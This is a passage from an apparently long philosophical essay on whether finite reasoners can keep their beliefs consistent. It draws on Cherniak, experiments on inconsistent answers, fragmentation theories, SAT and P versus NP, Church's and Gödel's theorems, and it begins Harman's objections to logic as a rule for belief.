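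Memory can be divided too little or too much. Very large groups of beliefs take too long to search, while a mind with many small, sealed groups would consist of unrelated fragments. A mind with a few large, sealed groups would resemble several people. Cherniak does not claim that human memory strikes the best balance, only that some division is necessary. He also uses the model against the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who advised people not to believe that some of their beliefs are false, because believing this would make them inconsistent. Cherniak repeats that they very probably are inconsistent already, and adds that trying to eliminate every error would waste their limited time.

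### Asking people what they believe

If people repair inconsistencies mainly in working memory, they should become more consistent when they think of related beliefs together. In experiments published in 1960, the psychologist William McGuire reported that merely asking people to state their beliefs on logically related matters made those beliefs more consistent. He called this the *Socratic effect*. Cherniak regards it as an example of his strict standard in operation.

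One way this could happen is that stating two beliefs brings a third to mind. *Effects of reporting beliefs in syllogistically related propositions* describes an experiment in which 160 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire about statements of the form "X implies Y". Some questionnaires contained all three parts of a syllogism (A implies B, B implies C, so A implies C), while others left out one or more. The students later had to say which statements they had seen. They were much more likely to say they had seen a missing statement if they had reported their beliefs about others in the same syllogism. This is evidence about memory and does not show that anyone's beliefs became more consistent.

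Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, looked for inconsistency directly. They gave each of 500 American adults one of four sets of three questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Some participants answered in that order, so they had to commit to an answer about whales' hair before thinking about mammals. Others answered in the reverse order, so they already had the relevant facts in mind when they reached the question about hair.

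In the first order, 20.5 per cent of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent in the reverse order. These figures probably understate how many were inconsistent, because Sommer and Lombrozo counted anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question as consistent. They then showed participants all three of their answers and let them choose which to change. In the first order, 23 per cent wanted to change something, compared with 10.7 per cent in the reverse order. Of those, about 70 per cent picked an answer that had caused a conflict.

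Some of these people may have changed how they read a question rather than discovered a conflict in their beliefs. For example, someone might say that all ducks lay eggs, thinking of duck species, and then say that male ducks don't. In a second experiment, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 274 people one set of questions like those about whales and one like those about ducks. On the whale type, 21.9 per cent were inconsistent, and 42 per cent of these blamed their own answers. On the duck type, 37.7 per cent were inconsistent, but only 8 per cent of these blamed their answers, and nearly all the rest blamed how they had read the question.

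By the strictest count, 8 per cent of participants gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and blamed the answers themselves. This is good evidence that some people hold inconsistent beliefs about ordinary topics in which they have no stake. But a participant who had never considered whether whales have hair may have decided on the spot by picturing a whale, creating the inconsistency during the experiment. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about conflicts that lie unnoticed in memory for years.

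People also don't always repair a conflict between their beliefs when they have the chance. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev tested whether thought experiments that draw attention to inconsistent beliefs lead people to revise them, using 575 participants in three conditions. During the training, participants produced beliefs that were inconsistent with their earlier ones, but they did not spontaneously revise their beliefs. In the five studies in *Hidden conflicts*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) found that explaining an inconsistency made it harder for people to detect afterwards. So putting related beliefs side by side often makes people more consistent, but not reliably.

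### Judging a few sentences

People can also misjudge consistency when they have nothing to recall. In *Illusions in reasoning about consistency*, Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues (2000) asked participants whether short sets of sentences could all be true together. Their theory is that people try to imagine a possibility in which every sentence is true, and judge the set consistent if they find one. The task should therefore be harder when the first possibility they think of does not make every sentence true.

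Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto (2004), in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, illustrate this with two descriptions of what is on a table:

- If there is no apple, there is a banana. If there is a banana, there is also a cherry. There is a cherry but no apple.
- There is an apple or a banana, or both. Either there is no banana or there is a cherry. There is a cherry but no apple.

Both descriptions fit a table with a banana and a cherry but no apple. The first sentence of the first description suggests this possibility at once. The second description begins with an apple, so readers imagine one, discover from the last sentence that there isn't one and have to start again. The researchers gave problems of both types to 522 of the best high-school graduates in Italy, who had a 15 per cent advantage in accuracy on the "if" problems. Three of the same researchers ran a 2003 experiment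 using descriptions of a chair, in which 97 per cent of answers were correct when the first possibility worked and 39 per cent when participants had to find another.

Some problems mislead nearly everyone. Consider these two sentences, in which "or else" means that exactly one of the alternatives is true:

- The tray is portable, or else it is not both beautiful and heavy.
- The tray is portable and not beautiful.

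Most people think both sentences can be true, but they can't. If the tray is portable, the other alternative in the first sentence must be false, so the tray is both beautiful and heavy, which contradicts the second sentence. If the tray is not portable, the second sentence is false.

Johnson-Laird and colleagues attribute the mistake to a shortcut that saves memory. People keep track of what is true in each possibility and soon forget what is false in it. Here people imagine a portable tray and forget that the other alternative has to be false. In another experiment from 2003, with 459 participants, 86 per cent of answers were correct on control problems, where the shortcut does not cause errors, and 27 per cent on problems designed to produce illusions. Only 11 participants went against this trend.

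The experiments can show which demands people are able to meet and how much time and effort this takes, but not whether people owe it to themselves or anyone else to meet them. The results do not make the two sentences about the tray consistent, and likewise the fact that a fifth of people contradict themselves about whales does not make it rational to do so. Their wish to change their answers shows that they accept some norm of consistency, but that norm could be mistaken.

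The experiments also involve only two or three sentences at a time. Almost all philosophers agree that a person should repair an inconsistency this small once she has found it. The preface paradox concerns hundreds or thousands of beliefs, and none of these experiments tests how people treat a conflict they know about but cannot locate.

### Separate bodies of belief

Two people are trying to think of a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One thinks of it and the other gives up, although he would say "yes" at once if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, conclude that an account of what a person knows must also say for what purposes, and in what conditions, the knowledge is available to them.

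This is the main idea of *fragmentation*, the division of a mind's beliefs into separate bodies that guide thought and action in different situations. Elga and Rayo represent the second solver by a table with a separate set of credences for each situation:

| Situation | Credences that guide his choice |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | P₁, with a high credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
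| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | P₂, with a low credence in the same claim |

In situation c, he should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to Pc. Each set of credences obeys the laws of probability, but different sets may disagree.

Elga and Rayo explain why the simpler approach of keeping a single set of credences and letting it break some of those laws fails. A person who understands the word "and" should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. In general, if A obviously entails B, a competent person's credence in A should be no higher than her credence in B, which we can write as q(A) ≤ q(B). Suppose a long proof runs from A₁ to Aₙ, and each statement obviously entails the next. Then q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). A single set of credences that respects every easy step must therefore respect the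 whole proof, however hard it is to find. A person with several sets can respect each step when she attends to it without respecting all of them at once.

In 1982, David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own past beliefs. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south and that the two were roughly parallel. According to Lewis, one fragment of his beliefs contained the first and third claims and another contained the second and third. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed their conjunction. When he combined these beliefs, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest. Fragmentation thus offers a psychological explanation of why agglomeration fails, because a person can believe two claims without ever being in a position to put them together.

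Elga and Rayo do not say how the brain stores beliefs, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose a theory in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. They think people keep beliefs in separate stores, sometimes with copies of the same belief in several. On their theory, a conflict within one store automatically triggers a revision, but a conflict between two stores need not.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns to associate a bell with food in one room. Trainers then ring the bell without food in a second room until the dog stops salivating. When they return it to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Similar associations, in animals and people, have come back after as many as 160 trials designed to remove them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the training in the second room changed only the copy of the association that was active there.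 They offer a similar explanation for biased associations that weaken after an intervention and soon recover. These findings fit well with the idea that beliefs are kept in separate stores, but an association between a bell and food may not be a belief, so they are less direct evidence about how people store beliefs.

### Limits on processing

Hintikka's problem can still arise within a single fragment. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, consider someone who has all the premises and inference rules of a long proof in one fragment. In the theories they criticize, a fragment corresponds to a set of possible worlds, so this person counts as knowing the conclusion even if nobody has ever found the proof. Bjerring and Tang call this the problem of *local omniscience*.

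The philosopher Soysal points out that a chess player does not forget the rules or the position on the board while looking for a winning move. So in this case it seems ad hoc for a defender to reply that people who miss a conclusion never have all the premises and rules in one fragment.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* therefore proposes that limits on processing explain such lapses. It describes a machine that receives two formulas and has a fixed time to transform the first into the second by a rule of inference. If it succeeds, it reports that the first entails the second. The machine might succeed with s₁ and s₂, and with s₂ and s₃, yet run out of time with s₁ and s₃ because that task takes more steps. One can therefore explain the failure without dividing the machine's beliefs into fragments.

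The same paper applies this explanation to Lewis. Suppose one of his fragments contained the beliefs that the street ran east-west and that the railway was parallel to it. If fragments contain all their consequences, that fragment also contained the belief that the railway did not run north-south. He should have been disposed to say so or act on it in some situation. But someone with Lewis's beliefs might have no such disposition, because he has not yet put the two claims together. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers this as a framework rather than a finished theory. A full account of human reasoning would need measurements of how much time and effort different inferences take.

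Sommer and Lombrozo think that their results also count against fragmentation. The three questions about whales, mammals and hair seem to belong to one topic, so they should fall within one fragment, yet many people missed the conflict. If fragments are as small as single statements, they explain little. Sommer and Lombrozo suggest that inconsistency needs no special explanation, because nobody can check all their beliefs against one another, and people correct only the conflicts they notice.

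This evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute. Bendaña and Mandelbaum define stores by what a person can access together. They see no important difference between having two stores but being able to open only one at a time, and having one store but being able to search only half of it. On this definition, the whale answers could still come from different stores. But then calling the beliefs fragmented adds little to the observation that people did not recall them together.

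Which of the two explanations is right matters for Lai's argument that the consistency norm does not bind an author whose beliefs are divided. If limits on processing explain her lapses, she may have a single body of beliefs that she has not finished checking. The norm's assumption that her beliefs are unified would then be true, and only the effort of checking could excuse her lapses.

### What a larger working memory would change

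Cherniak's argument for two standards would apply unchanged to a finite reasoner that could hold 600 beliefs in mind instead of six, if it still kept most of its beliefs in an inert store. The looser standard would be unnecessary only if the reasoner could keep all its beliefs active at once. Cherniak allows that a reasoner with few enough beliefs and fast enough search might be able to check its whole store, but he says such a reasoner's problems would be fundamentally unlike ours.

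A reasoner's need for a filing system depends on both how much it has stored and how much it can hold in mind. Suppose it recalls beliefs at random. If it has N stored beliefs and room for k of them in working memory, the chance that a given pair is there together is k(k − 1) / [N(N − 1)]. With 10,000 stored beliefs and room for six, this is about 1 in 3.3 million. With room for 600, it rises to about 1 in 280. But if the store also grows a hundredfold, to a million beliefs, the chance falls back to about 1 in 2.8 million. A reasoner that learned as much as its memory allowed would therefore depend on good filing about as heavily as people do, and could still make Smith's mistake. Cherniak also notes that perfect retention would make the right belief harder to find.

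The illusions about trays are less likely to carry over to a reasoner with more memory. People have them because they save memory by leaving out what is false in each possibility. A reasoner with enough memory could keep that information and get the problems right, though it might still leave it out on harder problems that would fill even its larger memory.

The quiz contestant's case would change the most. A reasoner with room for 600 beliefs could hold all 196 capitals and its disclaimer in mind together. Unlike a person with room for six, it would then have the whole inconsistent set in working memory, where Cherniak's strict standard applies. If that standard requires full consistency, the reasoner would have to give up the disclaimer or some of its answers because of its larger memory, even though its evidence for each might be as good as the person's. But Cherniak's argument requires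 only that a reasoner do better in working memory than in its store, which it could do while keeping all 197 beliefs.

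## Results about computation: how many beliefs a finite reasoner can check

A reasoner with room for 600 beliefs in working memory could hold its beliefs about all 196 capitals at once, but it would still have to test whether they could all be true together. How long the test takes depends on the method and on how the beliefs are connected. The best-known calculation shows that the most obvious method becomes unworkable at fewer than 150 statements.

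### Truth tables and Cherniak's 138

The obvious way to check whether beliefs are consistent is to list every possible situation and look for one in which they are all true. For example, one description from the experiments on consistency was: if there is no apple, there is a banana; if there is a banana, there is a cherry; there is a cherry but no apple. It combines three simple statements, that there is an apple, that there is a banana and that there is a cherry. Each is true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations, and a *truth table* gives each one a line. The description is consistent because it is true on one line, where there is a banana and a cherry but no apple. Each additional simple statement doubles the number of lines, because it could be true or false in each of the existing situations, so a table for n simple statements has 2ⁿ lines.

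Here n counts simple statements, not beliefs. These statements are logically independent, meaning that they can be true or false in any combination. If a reasoner's beliefs were also independent, they would be consistent and need no test, because one possible combination is that all of them are true. Beliefs need a test when they link the same simple statements by "if", "or" and "not".

With 100 simple statements, the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ lines. A computer that checked a billion lines a second would need some 40 trillion years. In the 1980s Cherniak asked what an ideal computer could do instead. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, sets out the arithmetic:

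1. The computer checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. That is about 2.9 × 10²³ lines a second.
2. It has been running since the big bang, which he puts at 20 billion years ago, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
3. It has therefore checked about 1.8 × 10⁴¹ lines.
4. A table for 137 statements has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, so the computer would just have finished it. A table for 138 has 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so it would be only about half done.

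On the current estimate that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, the computer would already fail at 137. It might stop early on a larger table if the beliefs were consistent, because it would only need to find one line that made them all true. To show that they were inconsistent, it would have to check every line.

Cherniak argued against a principle of interpretation associated with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. It requires us to regard other people as perfectly consistent, apart from confusions they could correct. Cherniak answered that checking even this simple kind of consistency, which logicians consider trivial to decide in principle, would consume "literally cosmic resources".

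Faster hardware hardly helps. Doubling the computer's speed lets it handle one more statement, and making it a billion times faster adds about 30, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a 250-digit binary number is larger than the age of the universe measured in Planck times. A Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and physicists do not attach a clear meaning to shorter intervals. So a computer that checked one line of a truth table every Planck time could not finish the table for 250 statements in the age of the universe.

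Sharing the work among many computers would raise the limit only so far. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. Even if each operation checked a whole line of the table, that would be enough for at most 398 statements. A quantum computer could search the table in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which would raise Cherniak's limit from 137 statements to about 274.

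### Testing a few beliefs at a time

A reasoner could instead test small groups of its beliefs. The number of groups of size k among N beliefs is N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1) / k!, which for small k grows roughly as Nᵏ, much more slowly than 2ᴺ. The table gives the numbers for a reasoner with 10,000 beliefs that can test 10¹⁸ groups a second. Current supercomputers could not test groups that fast, because the fastest perform about 10¹⁸ arithmetical operations a second and testing a group would take more than one operation.

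| Size of group | Number of groups | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | Less than a billionth of a second |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 23 minutes |
| 7 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 23 days |
| 8 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 78 years |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10³³ | 87 million years |

Cherniak puts the capacity of human working memory at six items. This reasoner could therefore check, in under half an hour, every combination of beliefs that a person with the same 10,000 beliefs could think of together. It would find any conflict as small as the one about whales, mammals and hair, so these tests would be well worth running.

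But the 10,000 beliefs could pass them all and still be inconsistent. Suppose someone believes that runner 1 finished a race ahead of runner 2, runner 2 ahead of runner 3, and so on up to runner 1,000, who finished ahead of runner 1. These 1,000 beliefs cannot all be true, but any 999 of them describe a possible finishing order. A reasoner that tested every group of up to 999 beliefs would therefore find nothing wrong.

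The conflict in the preface paradox is also of this kind, because if the author's statements are independent, the conflict disappears when she sets any one of them aside.

On some subjects, checking beliefs in small groups is enough to show that all of them are consistent together. If 10,000 witnesses each give a range of dates for the same fire, and every two ranges overlap, then at least one date fits all the testimony. But a reasoner can rely on this only if it knows that its beliefs have such a form.

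### Why the worst case can mislead

Cherniak's number is a limit on checking beliefs with a truth table, and nobody checks a large set of beliefs that way. People who use it to argue that checking is impossible face the objection that better methods exist, and that the sets of beliefs reasoners actually have may be much easier to check than the worst cases.

Consistency is easy to check when beliefs fall into blocks that share no simple statements. If each block is consistent, so is the whole set, because nothing in one block can conflict with anything in another. Suppose a reasoner's beliefs involve 10,000 simple statements in 500 separate blocks of 20. Checking them takes 500 truth tables of about a million lines each, or some 500 million lines in all, which an ordinary computer could check in seconds. A single table for all the beliefs would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lines. This method works only if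 the blocks really are separate. Microbiologists before Fleming kept their facts about moulds in two groups that were not separate, because both concerned the same clear spots.

Beliefs are also easy to check if they are all plain facts, rules of the form "if these things are true, so is that", or denials that certain things are all true together. Logicians call these *Horn clauses*. A reasoner can start with the facts, apply the rules until they yield nothing new, and check whether the results violate a denial. Suppose Ines believes that today is Monday, that if it is Monday, the museum is closed, that the museum is open, and that it is not both closed and open. She applies the rule and concludes that the museum is closed, then sees that this and her belief that it is open violate the denial, so she finds the conflict in two steps. A reasoner needs to apply each rule only once, so the work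 grows slowly with the number of beliefs.

The preface belief is a denial of this sort, and the author believes each statement in the book as a plain fact. A simple program could therefore detect her inconsistency in a single pass through the book. She can't use the results about computation as an excuse, though a mathematician whose axioms contain a hidden conflict might be able to.

For beliefs in general, the task is the *satisfiability problem*, or SAT, which is to determine whether the simple statements in a formula can be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers have to solve it when they verify circuit designs, for example, so programmers have worked for decades on programs called satisfiability solvers. A modern solver tentatively makes one statement true or false and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible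 and records a rule against combining them again. One such rule can eliminate an enormous number of lines of the truth table.

Solvers now routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of simple statements, and sometimes millions, and they have settled open questions in mathematics. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to study whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They found that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way but those up to 7,825 cannot. In effect, they showed that a set of requirements on 7,825 simple statements is inconsistent, whereas Cherniak's machine would have failed at 138. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof 200 terabytes long.

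Yet a solver can also fail on a problem that a child finds obvious. For example, 20 hotel guests cannot each have a room to themselves if the hotel has only 19 rooms. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that in *resolution*, the proof method that underlies many automated provers, the shortest proofs of such facts grow exponentially with the number of guests. Two years later Samuel Buss found that more ordinary systems of logic have fairly short proofs of the same facts, so the difficulty came from resolution.

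So 138 statements are not a general limit on what a finite reasoner can check, but a solver still might not be able to check everything a person believes. Solvers do well on industrial formulas because those formulas have a structure the programs can exploit, which a person's beliefs may lack. Someone would also have to translate the beliefs into a formula, and many beliefs are about amounts, times or all things of some kind, which simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" express poorly.

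### P versus NP

Is there a method, perhaps still undiscovered, that would test any such set of beliefs quickly? Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. They call this *polynomial time*, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly *check* a proposed solution showing that the answer is "yes". SAT belongs to NP because a computer can take a proposed situation and quickly check whether each of the reasoner's beliefs is true in it.

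SAT is also *NP-complete*, which means that every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast general test of consistency would therefore provide a fast way to solve all of them, including scheduling and code-breaking problems for which decades of effort have produced no fast method. Such a test exists if and only if P = NP, which is still an open question.

Whether P equals NP was still a major unsolved question on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), although AI systems had just solved a related one. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute a certain quantity from a table of numbers, and complexity theorists had regarded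 it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Proving P ≠ NP may be much harder. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June 2026 that nobody had a viable approach to it. He advised would-be solvers to start by proving that SAT has no method whose running time grows only as n², and said they would fail at that too.

Almost all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, no method can test every set of beliefs for consistency in polynomial time. That would not settle how hard a typical set is, and solvers might continue to handle most of the sets anyone cares about. If P = NP, the polynomial-time method might still be too slow to use. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson admits that a method taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps officially counts as efficient, while one taking 1.00000001ⁿ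 steps counts as inefficient but would be far quicker in practice. He defends the standard by saying that such cases have rarely come up.

A reasoner with consistent beliefs can prove their consistency briefly if it is lucky enough to find a situation in which they are all true. There may be no brief way to prove that a set of beliefs is inconsistent. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a system of logic with reasonably short proofs of all such inconsistencies exists only if the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt. If they are right, some fairly small sets of beliefs are inconsistent, but no reasoner of any practical size could write out a proof of it.

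### Degrees of belief are no easier to check

Credences also have to be consistent with one another, so a reasoner doesn't avoid these problems by having credences instead of beliefs. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that it will be sunny and 0.8 that it will be windy. Her credence that it will be both must be at least 0.6, because the probability that it won't be sunny or won't be windy is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If her credence that it will be both is 0.5, she violates the laws of probability.

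Testing credences for probabilistic coherence is at least as hard as testing beliefs for consistency:

1. Take any set of beliefs and imagine a reasoner with credence 1 in each of them.
2. If the beliefs are consistent, there is a situation in which they are all true. Giving that situation probability 1 makes all the credences coherent.
3. If the credences are coherent, the beliefs are certain to be true together, so there must be a situation in which they are.
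4. So a test for coherence would also be a test for consistency.

Deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because any m coherent credences fit some assignment of probabilities to at most m + 1 situations, and a computer can check such an assignment quickly.

A reasoner can ensure that its credences are coherent by defining them with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that records which statements depend directly on which others, with a small table of probabilities for each statement. Any properly completed network describes coherent credences. If each of 100 statements depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 800 numbers, whereas a complete list of situations would need about 10³⁰. But calculating the credence in a particular statement from a large network can be as hard as SAT, so a reasoner could have coherent credences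 and be unable to find out what some of them are.

*On Learning to Prove* (2019) shows that no program, even with unlimited time, could compute a logically omniscient reasoner's credences in statements about all things of some kind. This follows from a 1936 theorem that also limits the testing of all-or-nothing beliefs.

### When no method is guaranteed to finish

A truth table always finishes, however long it takes, but a test for beliefs in *first-order logic*, the standard logic of "every" and "some", may never finish. Suppose a reasoner believes that every star has a brighter star, that if one star is brighter than a second and the second is brighter than a third, the first is brighter than the third, and that no star is brighter than itself. If there is at least one star, these beliefs can all be true only if there are infinitely many, so the reasoner can't test them by listing finite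 situations one after another.

Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises, so there is no general test of consistency either. A computer can derive consequences one at a time, and if the beliefs are inconsistent, it will eventually find a contradiction. If it hasn't found one, however long it has run, the beliefs may be consistent, or the shortest contradiction may take longer to reach.

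Cherniak observes that the "perfect logician" of standard theories of rationality would have to be able to decide whether any given first-order formula is valid, which Church proved no algorithm can do. Even a computer with unlimited time and storage could not match such a reasoner. A more capable finite reasoner can decide more cases, but it comes no closer to being able to decide all of them.

Church's result does not apply to many ordinary beliefs. If the beliefs concern a known, finite list of things, such as 196 countries, one can replace "every country" with a long conjunction and use truth tables again. A guaranteed test also exists for beliefs that only attribute properties to things, without relating one thing to another, such as "all mammals have hair". But the hardest sets of such beliefs take exponentially long to test, and this has been proved without assuming that P differs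 from NP.

Limiting the length of the contradiction also makes the problem solvable in principle. In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about the similar question of how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The machine could try every string of n symbols, but Aaronson remarks that the stars would die long before a computer had checked 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Gödel saw that if the time grew only as n or n², a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, because they would have no reason to think further about a problem once the machine had found no proof of any length worth considering. Whether this task has a polynomial-time method is again the P versus NP question. If such a method existed and was fast in practice, a reasoner could rule out every contradiction short enough to matter to it, but not longer ones.

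### What Gödel's second theorem rules out

Could a reasoner prove its own consistency instead of searching for contradictions? Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is often taken to show that it can't. The theorem concerns a theory F whose axioms a program could list and which contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Such a theory can express facts about its own proofs by coding them as numbers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

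1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true if and only if F does not prove G.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove G. Otherwise F could also check that proof and conclude that G is provable, which contradicts G.
3. F contains enough arithmetic to carry out step 2 itself. So it proves "if F is consistent, then G".
4. If F also proved that F is consistent, it would therefore prove G.
5. By step 2, a consistent F does not prove G. So a consistent F does not prove that F is consistent.

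Suppose a reasoner accepts the axioms of F and believes only what it can prove from them. If it is consistent, it will never believe the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency.

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. A proof in F that F is consistent would therefore not reassure someone who doubted F, so lacking such a proof is a smaller loss than it may seem.

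The theorem also allows other grounds for believing that a theory is consistent. A stronger theory can prove the consistency of a weaker one, as standard set theory does for the usual axioms of arithmetic, although anyone who doubts the weaker theory will probably doubt the stronger one too. A reasoner can also believe that a theory is consistent without proving it. Mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent partly because so many people have used it for so long without finding a contradiction. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) adds that one could easily program a computer to state that it believes a formal system is consistent and to answer questions about its reasons. Confidence without proof can be misplaced. Gottlob Frege believed that his system for the foundations of arithmetic was consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902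 with a contradiction.

If F is consistent, it can also prove, for any particular length, that no contradiction has a proof of that length or shorter. It cannot prove the single statement that covers all lengths. Logical inductors, a formal model of uncertainty about mathematics, become confident of the claims about particular lengths for their own axioms without working through every proof.

The theorem does not apply to every set of beliefs either. A reasoner can show that a list of historical claims is consistent by describing a situation in which all of them are true. The theorem also provides no evidence that any reasoner is inconsistent. Having found errors in one's earlier books supports a preface belief, but failing to prove that one's axioms are consistent does not.

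### More capable reasoners have more to check

A reasoner that becomes faster usually acquires more beliefs too, and testing them can take up the time that the extra speed saves. If it has a hundred times as many beliefs, it has about 10,000 times as many pairs to test and about a trillion times as many groups of six, so it would have to become about a trillion times faster to test the groups of six in the same time as before.

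People already have far more than 10,000 items in memory. Cherniak roughly estimates the number at three million. A person lives for about 36 million minutes and, he supposes, learns something new in each. He subtracts a third for dreamless sleep and nine-tenths of the rest for forgetting, which leaves more than two million memories of particular events. To these he adds 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 general facts, 100,000 goals and 600,000 patterns of perception and movement.

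Many of these items are not beliefs, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. But suppose a reasoner has three million beliefs and tests 10¹⁸ groups a second. It could test every group of four in 39 days. Testing every group of five would take 64,000 years, and testing every group of six would take 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. At the same speed, the reasoner with 10,000 beliefs tested every group of six in 23 minutes.

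The reasoner might do better to test each new belief as it arrives. *Typical models* (2011) distinguishes *oblivious* reasoning, which answers each question without considering earlier answers, from reasoning that considers all of them. Oblivious reasoning can produce inconsistent answers. Considering earlier answers avoids this but is generally slower, because the reasoner has to keep track of everything it has said. Testing one new belief with every set of five old ones would take the reasoner just under a second if it already held 10,000 beliefs, and 64,000 years if it held three million.

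Communities of reasoners face the same problem. Cherniak quotes the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, who around 1970 reported estimates that journals were publishing 200,000 theorems a year. Ulam worried that there were more than "one can possibly survey". A reasoner that could read them all would still have to check how they fit together, and would probably add theorems of its own.

Better methods can offset this growth in a way that speed can't. A reasoner that kept its beliefs in separate blocks, or mostly as facts and simple rules, could easily check millions of them. But knowledge is often useful because it connects subjects, and each connection the reasoner discovered between two blocks would join them into a larger one. Its set of beliefs might therefore become harder to check as it understood more, even if the number of beliefs stayed the same.

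A finite reasoner can't check everything, so it has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, recommends weighing the expected benefit of further computation against the loss from delay. An author with an hour left before the printer's deadline would do better to check the dates her main argument depends on than a random sample of groups of six claims. Horvitz's advice is about using limited time well, and it leaves open whether the author still owes the consistency she has no time to ensure.

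## Normative arguments: whether inability cancels the requirement

People usually have no duty to do what they can't do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of Abe, who is pinned under a ten-ton truck, and Beth, who is nearby but can't lift it. It seems wrong to say that Beth ought to lift the truck, though she may well have a duty to phone for help. Philosophers call this principle "ought" implies "can". If it holds for belief, nobody has a duty to keep a set of beliefs consistent when checking it for consistency would take longer than the age of the universe.

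Inability may not cancel a requirement to believe something, even if it cancels a requirement to lift a truck. Suppose a mother has overwhelming evidence that her son committed a crime, but finds it so painful that she is psychologically unable to weigh it. Many people would still say that she ought to believe he is guilty. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued from cases like this in 1985 that some standards for belief lie beyond normal human limits. This "ought" seems to concern what the mother's evidence supports, and one can accept the judgement without blaming her. Whether inability cancels the requirement of consistency depends partly on which kind of "ought" the requirement involves.

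### Harman's four objections

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic is not a rulebook for belief. Logic describes relations among claims, for instance that one claim must be true if certain others are, and such a relation does not settle how anyone should change her mind. His target was the simple rule that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs and ought never to have inconsistent beliefs. Hartry Field condensed Harman's case into four objections, which Skovgaard-Olsen (2015), in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments*, quotes in full:

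1. *Dropping a premise.* Ines believes that the museum closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, so it follows that the museum is closed. But she can see visitors walking in. She should give up one of her beliefs rather than accept the conclusion.
2. *Clutter.* In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, someone who believes that she is wearing blue socks could infer that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. She would be foolish to fill her memory with such conclusions.
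3. *Known inconsistency.* It can be rational to keep beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent if one doesn't know how to repair them, as in the preface paradox.
4. *Unseen consequences.* Someone may believe the axioms of arithmetic and care a great deal about a statement that follows from them, although its shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

Of Harman's objections, only the one about unseen consequences rests on inability alone. A reasoner with unlimited powers would still sometimes have to drop a premise. Clutter would be less of a problem for a reasoner with a huge memory than it is for people, though no finite memory can hold infinitely many consequences. The writer in the preface paradox sees that her beliefs are inconsistent. So even someone who rejects "ought implies can" has to answer most of Harman's objections.

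### Bridge principles

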